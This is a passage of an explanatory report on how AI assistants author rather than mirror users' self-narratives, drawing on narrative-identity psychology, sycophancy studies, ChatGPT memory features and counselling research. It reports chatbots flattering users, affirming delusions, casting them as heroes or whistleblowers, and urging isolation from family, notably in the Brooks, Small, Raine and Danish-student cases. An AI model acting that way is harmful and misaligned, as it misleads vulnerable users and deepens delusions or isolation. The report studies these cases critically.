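# When an AI assistant supplies the user's self-narrative instead of reflecting it

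## What it means to author or to mirror a self-narrative

A self-narrative is the account a person gives of who they are and how they became that way. People have long worked out these accounts with parents, friends, partners and therapists, and many now do part of this with AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Sometimes the assistant's answer says things about the user that the user didn't say. Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, describes someone who tells a chatbot about an uncomfortable conversation at work. The chatbot replies that they were brave to have it, a view of the episode they might not have reached alone. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, starts from a similar worry that users can take generated text into their self-narratives, which blurs the boundary between their own expression and the system's.

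To find out whether it is common or harmful for an AI assistant to supply a user's self-narrative, we need a boundary between authoring and mirroring that two people could apply to the same conversation. To draw that boundary, we need some vocabulary from personality psychology.

### Life stories and trait ratings

The psychologist Dan McAdams did much to establish the idea of narrative identity. *Narrative Identity* (McAdams and McLean, 2013) defines it as "a person's internalized and evolving life story", which joins a reconstructed past to an imagined future and so gives the life some unity and purpose. What a person tells an interviewer or types to a chatbot is a telling of this internal story, and it may be shallow, tactful or out of date.

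*Self and Identity*, McAdams's teaching text for Noba, describes a sixteen-year-old who recalls that her parents divorced when she was five. Her mother often seemed depressed afterwards, and she tried to cheer her mother up and found she could. Friends now bring her their troubles with boyfriends, and she thinks she would like to be a marriage counsellor. Her account has a cause, a theme and a future, and she drew the connections herself.

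A personality questionnaire given to the same girl would instead measure her self-concept, meaning her beliefs about her own traits, abilities and character. Wehrle and Fasbender (2018), in *Self-Concept*, also include how a person feels about those beliefs. Researchers usually measure self-concept with rating scales. McAdams (1995), in *What Do We Know When We Know a Person?*, explains that to respond to an item like "I am not a cheerful optimist", people must compare themselves with others in general terms, leaving out when and with whom they are cheerful. The result is useful for forming an impression of someone, and McAdams calls it a "psychology of the stranger". He gives the example of Lynn, a freelance writer he and his wife met at a dinner party. By the end of the evening they could describe her as extraverted and a little neurotic, but they had no idea what story she told herself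 about her travels, her first marriage, or her parents, who she said had believed in their children too much.

McAdams writes that knowing Lynn's traits fully would tell him virtually nothing about her identity, and that her life story would yield almost no valid data on her traits. He is warning against deriving one from the other and does not report a measured correlation, so "virtually nothing" is probably emphasis. Even on a weaker version of his claim, if users rate themselves differently after talking to a chatbot, this shows that their self-concept has shifted, but not whether their life story has. The shift may also be brief. Chen and Critcher (2025), in *Self and Identity*, describe the "working self-concept", the part of a person's self-knowledge active at a given moment, which changes with the setting while the stored whole stays fairly stable.

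Both sorts of self-description can come from outside the person. An identity framing is any statement, label or metaphor that describes what kind of person someone is or what their life is about. It can be as short as one word or as long as a page.

### One message and five replies

In an invented example, a user opens a conversation with an assistant by writing, "I've just changed jobs for the third time in four years." The replies below are also invented, and each adds more to what the user said than the one above it.

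| Reply | What it adds | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| "You've just changed jobs for the third time in four years." | Nothing | Mirroring (repetition) |
| "So in four years you've started somewhere new three times." | Nothing of substance | Mirroring (paraphrase) |
| "All that starting over sounds tiring." | A feeling | Elaboration |
| "You are a builder." | A kind of person | Authoring (trait label) |
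| "You go where something needs building, and once it stands you move on. The first two moves taught you how. This one is where you get to use it." | A motive, a theme and a future | Authoring (life story) |

Mirroring means restating an identity framing that the user has already expressed, in the same or equivalent words. Strictly speaking, the repetition and the paraphrase mirror only a fact, because the message contains no identity framing. If the user had added "I'm a quitter", the reply "You see yourself as a quitter" would be mirroring in the full sense. The original message is useful because any claim about what kind of person wrote it must come from the reply.

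A single verb can keep a paraphrase from being "equivalent" to what the user said. Suppose the assistant had paraphrased the user's job history as "You keep leaving." The user never mentioned who ended those jobs, and two of the employers may have gone bankrupt. Researchers who code life stories score them for agency, which McAdams and McLean describe as the degree to which protagonists can affect their own lives. "Leaving" presents the job endings as the user's choices, so the paraphrase goes beyond mirroring even though it looks like a summary.

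Elaboration means drawing out something the user's words imply but do not state. The user could have written "I've got a new job", and chose to count. The count suggests that the number is on their mind, so a reply about how the moves feel has something to lean on. It is still a guess, since the user may be tired, embarrassed or rather proud. A feeling is also not yet an identity. For an elaboration that does touch identity, imagine the user had written "I never last anywhere", and the assistant had answered, "It sounds as if you've begun to think the problem is you." (Therapists draw a comparable line between simple and complex reflections.)

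Authoring means introducing an identity framing that the user's words neither state nor imply, such as "You are a builder." A rough test is whether the same words would have supported a rival label equally well. Three jobs in four years could describe a builder, a drifter, a climber, or someone unlucky in their employers, so the message gives no reason to prefer "builder". Like a trait rating, the label describes the person in general, with no indication of when or why it applies.

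The life story explains the moves by tying them together under one theme and making the earlier ones causes of the latest. It also presents what might look like instability as an apprenticeship, which is close to what researchers who code life stories call a redemption sequence, in which a bad stretch leads to a good outcome. McAdams and McLean use "meaning making" for the step in which a storyteller draws "a semantic conclusion about the self" from the events of a story. In this exchange, the assistant drew that conclusion from events the user supplied. According to Noba, a person ordinarily supplies both the events and the conclusion, as an "autobiographical author" who tells a story, watches how listeners respond and edits it accordingly.

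None of these boundaries is sharp. If the user had spent the previous ten messages describing how much they loved setting up a clinic's booking system from scratch, "You are a builder" would be closer to elaboration, or perhaps even a fair summary. Two careful readers could also disagree about whether a count of job changes implies weariness. And nobody invents their life story entirely on their own. Noba describes culture as a menu of plots and character types from which people choose, and the restless builder is surely one of those types.

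Here, "model-originated" and "user-originated" describe only who first introduced a framing in the recorded conversation, which a coder can look for in a transcript. If the word "builder" first appears in the assistant's reply, the framing is model-originated, even if the user's sister has called them a builder for years. Adoption is the user's later use of the framing as their own self-description, and internalisation is adoption that lasts outside the conversation and affects how they think or act.

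Mirroring in this report differs from an older idea in social psychology, the sociologist Charles Cooley's "looking-glass self". Cooley's idea is that people come to see themselves through the eyes of others. His mirror shows them what someone else thinks of them, which may well be news to them. Calling the user a builder would therefore count as mirroring in Cooley's sense, but here it counts as authoring.

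### Origin, truth, request and tone

It is tempting to treat an authored framing as a false one, or a presumptuous one. Origin settles neither point.

"You are a builder" might be accurate. McAdams reviews evidence that trait judgements based on careful observation reflect real differences in behaviour, so such a label can be right or wrong, and former colleagues could confirm it. A life story is harder to check. The dates of the moves and the reasons for them are more or less matters of record, but the claim that all three were really about building is an interpretation. Osler doubts that fully accurate self-narration is possible, but still holds that something has gone wrong when a cruel person understands themselves to be self-sacrificing. It seems right to hold self-narratives to a loose standard that still allows some of them to be wrong.

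Mirroring a user's self-narrative can still reinforce false or dangerous beliefs. Osler discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested in 2021 over an attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II and who was later diagnosed with psychosis. Chail believed he was a highly trained assassin, and his companion chatbot on the app Replika affirmed this. Osler considers the story Chail's own, and she distinguishes this danger from that of users deferring to a chatbot's interpretation of their lives. In her view, Chail had too much control over the narrative, and nothing in the conversation challenged it.

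Users also ask for framings. Someone who writes "What do you think this says about me?" has invited an answer that goes beyond their words, and an assistant that only repeated the facts would be unhelpful. The request may well make it acceptable for the assistant to author a framing, but the framing is still the assistant's idea.

Tentativeness also doesn't determine whether an assistant is authoring or mirroring. "I wonder whether you're someone who likes beginnings" seems easier to turn down than "You are a builder", but both bring a new framing into the conversation. A flat assertion can be pure mirroring if the user asserted it first.

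### Flattery and sycophancy

People most readily confuse who originated a self-narrative with whether it is flattering, because of the attention researchers have given to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. Definitions vary. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the popular one to Sharma and colleagues, who call a response sycophantic if it aligns with the user's beliefs over the truth. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) extend this to the user's preferences and self-concept, and propose a rule with three conditions that must all hold: the user gives a cue, the response shifts towards it, and the shift damages what they call epistemic integrity, for instance by leaving a doubtful premise unexamined. So far they have tried the rule only in a pilot of 48 items.

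On that rule "You are a builder", sent in answer to the bare message, is probably not sycophantic, because the user expressed no self-concept for the reply to shift towards. (The rule does allow implicit cues, and one could argue that a person who counts their job changes is fishing for reassurance.) Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, could well classify the same reply the other way. They score excess praise as

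$$X = \max(0,\; P - W)$$

where $P$ is the praise in the response and $W$ is the praise the context warrants. $W$ rises as the quality of the user's contribution exceeds what one would expect of that user. The formula requires no cue, so an unearned compliment counts even when nobody fished for it. It also has no term for who thought of the compliment first.

Under any of these definitions, sycophancy can occur without authoring, and authoring without sycophancy. If the user had written "I outgrow every employer I have" and the assistant, knowing nothing about why any of the jobs ended, had answered "You really do outgrow them", it would have flattered the user by repeating their own narrative, without authoring one. Answering the bare message with "You run when the work gets difficult" would be authoring, but not flattery. Sycophancy can also be unpleasant, since an assistant that simply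 agrees with "I'm a quitter" affirms a self-concept without examining it.

The two can coincide. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate depended heavily on the subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning. A conversation about why someone keeps changing jobs is closer to moral reasoning in that it has no answer key. But the researchers did not test talk about the self, and their totals combine praise of the person ("You're brilliant"), which is an identity framing, with praise of effort and results, which is not. What counts as excessive is also partly subjective. Two veteran schoolteachers who judged the same responses reached a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

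*Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues that "complacent" describes language models' output better than "sycophantic", because a sycophant flatters to gain some advantage and models have no interests to advance. The objection is fair when the word is used carelessly, and it applies equally to "author". Here, "sycophantic" and "author" refer to what appears in a conversation and don't imply that a model wants or intends anything.

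Training can explain this behaviour without assuming that the assistant has a motive. After a language model has learned to predict text, people compare pairs of its responses and pick the better one. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the assistant so that its responses score higher. Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of optimisation may favour rapport over correction when user satisfaction is rewarded. The score normally applies to the whole response, so a rater who likes "You are a builder" rewards that label along with the rest of the reply, without having to consider whether the user or the assistant came up with it.

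## How assistants introduce new identity framings

The assistant said "You are a builder" to the user who had changed jobs, although the user had never used the word "builder". A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is a likely continuation of the text before it. That text includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and, in many products, notes about the user from earlier chats. This process does not require the model to base its statements about the user on what the user has said.

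In documented conversations, assistants have introduced new framings by adding them to the end of a summary, giving the user a role in a familiar plot, writing a requested portrait, and drawing on a stored description of the user. An assistant can do several of these in one conversation.

### A summary that keeps going

Suppose the assistant had answered the job-changer, "So that's three new starts in four years. Most people would find that frightening. You'd clearly rather build something than look after it." The assistant first paraphrases the user, then compares them with other people, which the user hadn't done, and finally makes a claim about what kind of person they are. Each step is fairly small. The model generates its next reply from a conversation that now includes its own claim alongside the user's words, so a later reply can easily treat the claim as settled.

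Something like this seems to have happened to Micky Small, a Californian screenwriter who told her story in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* in June 2026. In April 2025, after using ChatGPT for her scripts for about a year and a half, Small asked it how long they had been working on stories together. It answered a year and a half, but added that they had been "building worlds" for "much longer". Small believes in past lives and wanted to know more. ChatGPT then told her she was at least 12,000 years old and had been an Egyptian priestess in one life and a French cabaret singer in another. It also promised her an Emmy and a soulmate called Aven. Small went to meet Aven twice, at a beach and at a bookshop, but nobody came.

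Small shared hundreds of pages of logs with CBS News, but the account of the opening question is her own, and she has told it differently elsewhere. Bond (2026), in *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*, reported for NPR that Small was doing her regular writing when ChatGPT wrote, "I have been with you through lifetimes, I am your scribe." In that version she was 42,000 years old. Small firmly told Bond that she had never prompted any talk of past lives.

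In both versions, ChatGPT made the first claim about who Small was. Going by her account, the framing probably originated with the model, but neither outlet printed the opening exchange or reported whether reincarnation had come up before, perhaps in one of her scripts. Small described the process well when she told Bond that the chatbot reflected what she wanted to hear, "but it was also expanding upon what I wanted to hear".

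Chad Nicholls, a fifty-year-old from Ohio with a background in coding, went to ChatGPT for parenting advice and moved on to his own childhood trauma. He told CBS News that after hours of this, ChatGPT said he was teaching it empathy by sharing his experience and had discovered a new method of training AI. Both claims had some basis in what he had done, since he had talked at length about feelings to an AI system, but by his account he had not called himself a discoverer of anything. He then planned a free chatbot to help other people process trauma, which seems to have been his own idea. He didn't just adopt the new identity but internalised it, putting six months and a good deal of money into the plan and withdrawing from his family.

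Both episodes began in spring 2025. Small was using GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI criticised as too sycophantic and retired in February 2026, and newer models may well behave differently. Such episodes are also extreme. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause. With 800 million weekly users, that is still more than half a million people.

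### Character labels and diagnoses

An assistant often adds a new claim about the user with a single word, such as "brave". When Small sat in her car after the failed meeting at the beach, ChatGPT apologised for having misled her. Bond reports that it then reverted to its earlier persona and told her she had been brave to go. Osler's invented chatbot also called its user brave, with no obvious harm. In Small's case, the failed meeting was evidence against the chatbot's story, but calling her brave meant that the evening could now be taken as evidence of her good character.

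A diagnostic label does more than a character label, because it groups scattered behaviour under one condition, offers a cause and suggests what to do next. If a user mentions missed appointments and the assistant answers that this sounds like ADHD, the assistant has introduced that framing. A label can also steer a user away from a diagnosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a clinical case report, describes a man in his thirties who arrived at an emergency department after a week of severe insomnia, pressured speech and grandiose beliefs. The episode began with heavy use of psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. ChatGPT reportedly affirmed his "spiritual awakening" and played down the possibility that he was manic. The report calls the awakening "perceived", which suggests that the idea was his, but this doesn't settle who used the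 phrase first.

The origin of the belief is clearer in a case that PsyPost summarised. A medical professional who had been awake for thirty-six hours came to believe that her dead brother had left a digital version of himself for her to find. She urged GPT-4o to use "magical realism energy" to help her reach him, and the chatbot at first said it could not replace him. She brought the belief to the conversation, and it was more about her brother than about herself.

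### A role in a familiar plot

Longer framings need a plot, and models have learned many plots. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (Roine, Refsum and Rettberg, 2026) examines how chatbots use plots in long conversations, through literary close reading of transcripts. The researchers call what they found "affirmative narration", which means moving a story forward by affirming the other party.

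They compare it to the "yes, and" rule of improvised theatre, under which a performer accepts whatever a partner offers and adds to it. They say the chatbot version is closer to "yes, and yes", because chatbots validate the user at every stage, while improvisers also develop a scene through resistance and tension.

Three mechanisms help chatbots introduce new identity framings. First, the chatbot's language leads the user to read it as an intelligent, reliable character. Second, its replies draw on masterplots, which are story templates that recur throughout a culture and supply roles as well as events. Third, the characters and plots both affirm the user and separate them from other people. Roine and colleagues explain how roles work using ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that simulated a psychotherapist by repeating keywords and asking stock questions. ELIZA's script had lines only for the therapist,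 but anyone who typed to it took the role of client. Similarly, a chatbot that plays the helper can cast the user as the hero without ever writing "you are".

Their fullest example is Allan Brooks, a Canadian corporate recruiter who came to believe over three weeks in May 2025 that he had developed a new mathematical framework, Chronoarithmics. When he expressed doubts and pointed out that he hadn't finished high school, ChatGPT cited Michael Faraday and Leonardo da Vinci and said that formal education "often teaches people what to think, not how to think". ChatGPT thus recast his lack of schooling, which had been a reason for doubt, as a qualification for being a lone inventor.

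When Brooks asked for real-world applications, ChatGPT ran simulations that appeared to crack standard encryption and urged him to warn people, which cast him as the hero of a thriller. He wrote to government agencies and security companies and got no reply. ChatGPT then wrote that surveillance by a national security agency was "now probable", which made him the whistleblower in a conspiracy story. Each time, ChatGPT responded to Brooks's doubt by giving him a role in which the doubt no longer mattered. Brooks also gave ChatGPT a role, likening it to the butler-like assistant in the Iron Man films and naming it Lawrence. The episode ended when he consulted Google's Gemini, which answered that he had seen a language model's ability to generate convincing but false narratives.

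In the exchanges that the New York Times published, ChatGPT introduced Faraday and the surveillance. It is less clear whether Brooks or ChatGPT first called the mathematics groundbreaking. Brooks now campaigns on the risks of chatbots, and Roine and colleagues warn that he has probably chosen which parts of his conversations to show.

An early case has less to do with the user's self-narrative. In February 2023, the journalist Kevin Roose spent two hours talking with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing. He asked how it felt about its rules, and later suggested that its makers feared it would grow too powerful and betray them. Bing replied in the role of a rebellious machine. When Roose typed that he trusted it and liked it, the chatbot declared its love for him. He eventually got the ordinary search assistant back by asking for help buying a rake. Roose had prompted most of these shifts, and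 the framings mainly described Bing. At most, they cast him as its beloved, a role he tried to decline.

In the gravest cases, Adam Raine, sixteen, and Zane Shamblin, twenty-three, died by suicide in 2025, and both deaths led to lawsuits against OpenAI. In the chats quoted in the lawsuits, Roine and colleagues find the story of a misunderstood loner with one true friend, followed by that of a lonely fighter. ChatGPT told Raine that it was "wise to avoid opening up to your mother". It told Shamblin that he had been "strong as hell for lasting this long". ChatGPT was countering the idea that Shamblin was weak, which he may have expressed himself, but the excerpt does not include what he had written. Roine and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers picked the excerpts to support a case, and take no position on whether ChatGPT caused the deaths.

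Roine and colleagues' cases cannot support their claim that the same mechanisms are present in all interactions with chatbots. Every conversation they analyse is long, and each became public because something strange or terrible happened in it. They may be right that the plots also serve to keep the user coming back, but they read transcripts and did not examine how developers trained the models. A model that only continued each story with its most likely next turn might produce much the same text.

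Their close reading of how Brooks's doubts turned into roles is better supported, as is their point that his plots never reached an ending. Nobody celebrated the breakthrough or exposed the conspiracy, so he never had a moment to look back and ask what it had all meant. People ordinarily make meaning from events that have already happened, but Brooks received the conclusion before the events, which were always still to come.

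### Portraits on request

Users often ask assistants to describe them, and since December 2025 ChatGPT has offered such a description as a product. "Your Year with ChatGPT" is a recap modelled on Spotify Wrapped, the music service's annual summary of a listener's habits. It contains a poem about the user's year, an award and a personality archetype. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT's attempt at Spotify Wrapped is more embarrassing than any song list*, a technology reporter says ChatGPT labelled him a Navigator. Other archetypes include Creative Debugger and Visionary Voyager.

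The product sorts users into its own categories based on a year of their conversations. A user labeled a "Navigator" therefore asked for the framing but did not come up with it. It came at least partly from whoever drew up the list. According to India Weekly, OpenAI put the share of Navigators at 22.9% of users, so the label gives little information about any one of them.

It also seems to have done the reporter no harm. His recap listed him among the first 0.7% of ChatGPT's users, with more than 8,000 messages sent that year, and included a poem about his habit of testing new AI features. He tests AI features for a living, so this was accurate, if embarrassing. A reporter at Android Authority received a poem about prepaid services, towers, alternate timelines and dinosaurs, and said it made as little sense as the chats it was based on. Neither reporter thought the result revealed anything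 new about who they were. Most people probably give their year-end portraits about that much attention.

People also write their own prompts for this. *CHATGPT özeti için Spotify Wrapped promptu girerek 2026 yılına göz atın* (2026), published by the Turkish outlet TGRT Haber in December 2026, described a prompt that has ChatGPT review a year of chats and report the user's interests, frequent topics, personal goals and important turning points. Turning points differ from the other items because choosing them means interpreting the user's story, whereas anyone can count how often a topic came up. A user who asks for them leaves some of that interpretation to ChatGPT.

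In 2025, a Danish student in his twenties who was writing his master's thesis uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. "It felt as though it knew me," he later told a newspaper. He began writing to it much more, and over about four weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement, which he and ChatGPT called the Herd. He also believed he had a method of predicting the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs.

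His family eventually took him to a psychiatric emergency department, where he compared himself to Winston Churchill. Doctors diagnosed a manic episode with psychotic symptoms. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness. Seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and was working full time.

His psychiatrist read the whole chat log and found that ChatGPT had consistently reinforced the delusions and urged him to keep his thoughts from people who didn't understand him. ChatGPT supplied the assessment, though the diary was his own. It is unclear from the published account whether he or ChatGPT first proposed that he was a member of the Herd. He and his doctors believe that ChatGPT contributed to the illness. He was also under strain from his thesis, a foot injury and serious illness in the family, and nobody can know how those months would have gone without the chatbot.

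### Descriptions kept in memory

Windows Central reported that the annual recap "Your Year with ChatGPT" was available only to people who had turned on both saved memories and chat history. In ordinary conversations too, these features give the model a description of the user before the user types anything.

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short notes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2,050 of these notes from 80 regular users, who requested their own data under European privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT saved 96% of the notes without an explicit request such as "remember" or "note that". The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the notes and checked a sample by hand. By this classification, 52% contained something psychological, most often a wish or a goal. One note recorded that the user "has a fear of failure", particularly over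 career decisions.

The researchers also had GPT-4o judge how well each note followed from what the user had written. These three were typical of their ratings:

| What the user asked for | What ChatGPT stored | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to put to an employer at a job interview | The user is preparing for a job interview | Paraphrased |
| Cheap meals that would give more energy | The user wants to improve his energy by adjusting his diet | Logically inferred |
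| "Give me bands like Nirvana" | "User likes Nirvana." | Weakly supported |

The Nirvana note is a minor, harmless case of authoring, since people who ask for bands like Nirvana generally like Nirvana. Across the whole set, the judge rated 77% of notes as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Those categories roughly correspond to mirroring, elaboration and authoring, though many of the notes are not identity framings. Some of the "unsupported" notes came from files that the user had uploaded and the judge couldn't see.

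Dash and colleagues give a more reassuring headline figure, reporting that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in the user's context. They measure how many of a note's words also appear in the user's history, which includes earlier notes written by ChatGPT. The overlap falls to 63% when a note is compared with only the user's own messages in the same conversation, and to 47% when it is compared with only the message that triggered it. Overlap rises as more of the history is included, which Dash and colleagues take as a sign that older notes may influence newer ones. This is weak evidence, because a longer text will also contain more matching words by chance. But notes by ChatGPT still shouldn't count as the user's words if the aim is to find out whether a description started with the user.

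The notes are now the older system. In April 2025 ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations, using what OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* calls "insights" gathered from them. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced the current version in June 2026. A background process, which the company calls dreaming, writes a description of the user from many conversations and revises it over time. Users can read a summary of this description, arranged under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. The Decoder called these summaries "narrative dossiers".

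OpenAI's demonstration includes a small extension of the kind described above. Its imaginary user enjoys wildlife photography, prefers hotels with strong air conditioning and likes quiet dinners more than crowded bars. Asked to plan a few free days in Singapore, ChatGPT recommends the night safari and sensible mealtimes, and says of the air conditioning that "your requirement is unusually strict". The user may have said so in an earlier chat, or a model may equally have overstated a preference when summarising it, though the difference hardly matters for a hotel booking.

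It could matter more for the job-changer. ChatGPT's stored description of them might include a guess from the conversation about the third job, that they thrive on starting things. If they ask for help with a cover letter a month later, the reply might begin, "Since you thrive on starting things, lead with that." The reply only repeats the earlier guess, but the user may take it as independent confirmation because the same observation has now come up in two separate conversations. A description could meet all three of OpenAI's aims for good memory (carrying forward useful context, following preferences and constraints, and staying current) and still have begun as the model's guess.

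The mere fact of being remembered can also affect people. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues describe "James", a technology worker in New York with no psychiatric history, who came to believe over twelve weeks of conversation that he was on a mission to save the world. When ChatGPT began referring to earlier chats, he took this as evidence that he had helped create a sentient AI. It is unclear whether he or ChatGPT first spoke of a mission. Small blames the memory change of April 2025 for her own episode and those of many people she has since met. The timing fits, but in the same month OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and the effects of the two changes are hard to separate after the fact.

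Users can correct the summary, and ChatGPT may list sources under a reply that used personal context. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, cautions that the summary can omit details and that the sources may not include everything that shaped a response. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete the chat it came from. Users who want a reply that draws on no stored description can open a temporary chat and select "Unpersonalized" before the conversation starts.

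## How listeners and therapists change the story a person tells

Friends, parents and therapists also bring new framings into the stories people tell about themselves, and psychologists have studied this influence for decades. Most of the research on friends is about how attentively they listen. The research on therapists is more relevant to who authors the story, because therapists have to decide when to repeat a client's words and when to add to them.

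### Telling the story to someone

McLean, Pasupathi and Pals (2007), in *Selves Creating Stories Creating Selves*, proposed a model in which storytelling explains both stability and change in the self. Their model starts from "situated" stories, which a person tells on a particular occasion to a particular audience. Each telling can affect the person's self-concept and life story, which both affect what the person tells next. *The Episodic Man*, an article on what a psychological biography of Donald Trump can contribute to research on narrative identity, adds that people use their past stories to interpret new events and use new events to change those stories.

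Suppose the job-changer tells a friend about the third move as a joke about being unemployable. The friend doesn't laugh, and says it takes nerve to leave. The job-changer drops the joke the next time, and after a few more tellings sees all three moves as evidence of nerve. When the fourth job goes badly, leaving feels like the obvious choice. On this model, a remark the friend may not even remember has become part of the job-changer's life story.

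Parents influence their children's stories from early on. According to McAdams and McLean, parents who dwell on causes and feelings when discussing past events with small children tend to raise children who tell fuller stories about themselves. A four-year-old needs that help, and a parent who only mirrored what the child said would not provide it.

*Developing a Life Story* (Pasupathi, Mansour and Brubaker, 2007) uses the term "self-event connection" for a link the teller makes between something that happened and who they are. These links are the part of a story that matters most for identity. They can explain an event by a trait, as in "I left because I get bored," or explain a change in the person by an event, as in "Leaving taught me that I could." The assistant's statement "You go where something needs building" was the first kind of connection.

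Telling a story may change how the teller sees it. In the first of four studies in *How Storytelling Shapes Memory and Impressions of Relationship Events Over Time* (McGregor and Holmes, 1999), people told a story about a conflict in a fictional couple. Two weeks later, their impressions of who was to blame still leaned towards the story they had told, and biased memory of the facts did not explain this. The participants were not telling stories about themselves, but the result makes it more plausible that a person could come to believe a self-narrative by telling it.

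### What a listener's attention does

Janet Bavelas and colleagues (2000) had people tell a stranger about a close call of their own. Some listeners only had to listen, while others had a distracting task, such as counting the words that began with a certain letter. The distracted listeners winced and exclaimed less, and the people talking to them told their stories less well, particularly at what should have been the dramatic ending.

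*Inattentive listening undermines self-verification in personal storytelling* (Pasupathi and Rich, 2005) reports two studies with 100 pairs of same-sex friends, in which one friend told the other about a recent experience. Some listeners were attentive and some were distracted, and the first study also included disagreeable listeners. Distracted listeners tended to undermine the speaker's existing self-perception, which was that an activity interested them (in the first study) or that an event was typical of them (in the second). Disagreeable listeners did not have this effect. Pasupathi and Rich suggest that people may need a response more than they need agreement, perhaps because a friend who argues has at least heard what they said. If that holds for assistants, they can support a user's sense of who they are without being sycophantic.

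An attentive listener also gets a more interpretive story. In three studies with 220 young people, *The development of narrative identity in late adolescence and emergent adulthood* (Pasupathi and Hoyt, 2009) found that speakers gave responsive friends more meaning-laden accounts of everyday experiences. Whether the extra meaning lasts is less clear. *Distracted Listeners Reduce Detail Shared in Personal Memories* (Baime, Cantor and colleagues, 2022) also found that speakers gave attentive friends more facts and more interpretation, and it reported effects a month later. In the fuller results, from 128 pairs of friends on video calls, the later effect was on what the listeners remembered. Speakers with attentive friends recalled no more than other speakers.

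A listener's agreement may help a person keep the meaning they find in a memory. McLean and Pasupathi (2011) studied new romantic partners who had discussed important memories, and found that tellers were more likely to keep a meaning a month later if their partner had independently seen the same one. But the researchers did not assign partners to agree or disagree, and some meanings may have been obvious to everyone. Hiraoka, Kumagai and Yamasaki (2026), in *Empathy-Mediated Narrative Reconstruction of Autobiographical Memory*, drew on 54 studies of memory, narrative and empathy and also concluded that the causal pathways have yet to be established.

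The listening experiments varied how attentive the listener was and left the speaker to work out what the story meant. They make it likely that a chatbot that responds to the user's words in every reply will draw out more interpretation than a bored friend would. They don't show what happens when the listener supplies the interpretation, which experiments on labelling test more directly.

### Simple and complex reflections

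Motivational interviewing is a counselling style that William Miller and Stephen Rollnick first developed for people with drinking problems. The counsellor tries to let clients talk themselves into a change, and relies heavily on reflections, which restate what the client seems to mean.

Coders commonly assess these sessions with a manual called the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code. It classes a counsellor's reflection as simple if it adds little or no meaning or emphasis to what the client said, and as complex if it adds a substantial amount. A coder who cannot decide between the two records the reflection as simple. In the invented examples below, a client has said, "My wife keeps on about my drinking."

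| Counsellor's reply | Code | In terms of authorship |
|---|---|---|
| "She brings it up a lot." | Simple | Mirroring |
| "It's starting to worry you too." | Complex | Elaboration |
| "You're someone who can't bear to be managed." | Complex | Authoring |

The coding manual therefore defines where mirroring ends but does not distinguish elaboration from authoring. Adding meaning is part of good practice under the manual, whose benchmark is that at least half of a counsellor's reflections should be complex, since a counsellor who only repeats what the client says makes no progress. "You are a builder" could count towards that half, or fall under the manual's separate code for affirming a client's strengths.

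Motivational interviewing relies on the client to catch the counsellor's mistakes. Miller and Rollnick treat a reflection as a guess, and in one of their techniques, "continuing the paragraph", the counsellor says what the client might have said next. If the client answers "No, it's more that I'm bored", the counsellor is supposed to accept the correction. This works only if the client feels free to say no and the counsellor notices when a "yes" is half-hearted.

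Even simple reflections can steer a client, because the counsellor chooses which remarks to reflect. Charles Truax (1966) examined excerpts from only one patient's long course of therapy with Carl Rogers, the psychologist most associated with reflective, non-directive listening. Rogers responded with more warmth and empathy to some kinds of remark than to others, and the patient came to make several of the favoured kinds more often. In an experiment, Lisa Glynn and Theresa Moyers (2010) had counsellors switch back and forth within a session between motivational interviewing and a more neutral analysis of the client's drinking. Clients spoke more in favour of changing during the motivational interviewing. A counsellor could therefore steer a conversation even if the transcript contained almost nothing but the client's own words.

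### Formulations

John Heritage and Rod Watson (1979), conversation analysts who studied recorded talk turn by turn, used the term "formulation" for a turn that states the gist or upshot of what someone has said. They observed that a formulation preserves some of the earlier talk, deletes some and transforms the rest. It also calls for a reply, and people find it easier to confirm a formulation than to reject it.

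Telling the job-changer "You keep leaving" is a formulation in this sense. It preserves the repetition, deletes the new jobs and transforms the endings into choices. If the user answers "I suppose so", both parties have accepted the framing, and the assistant can build on it as common ground.

Kathy Davis (1986) traced how a client's problem was redefined during a first therapy session. The client described her difficulties with life at home as a wife and mother. Over the session, the therapist recast these as a problem of her own, that she hid her feelings behind a front, and the client gradually went along with it. Davis was critical because the new problem suited psychotherapy, while the original one might have called for a different arrangement at home. The therapist could reply that the client did hide her feelings, but the idea still came from the therapist.

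Each of the therapist's steps in that session was small and drew on something the client had said. The problem the pair ended up discussing involved a new self-description compared with the client's opening complaint, but someone who compared only neighbouring turns might see just elaboration. The same difficulty arises when an assistant's summaries continue past what the user said.

### Whose metaphor

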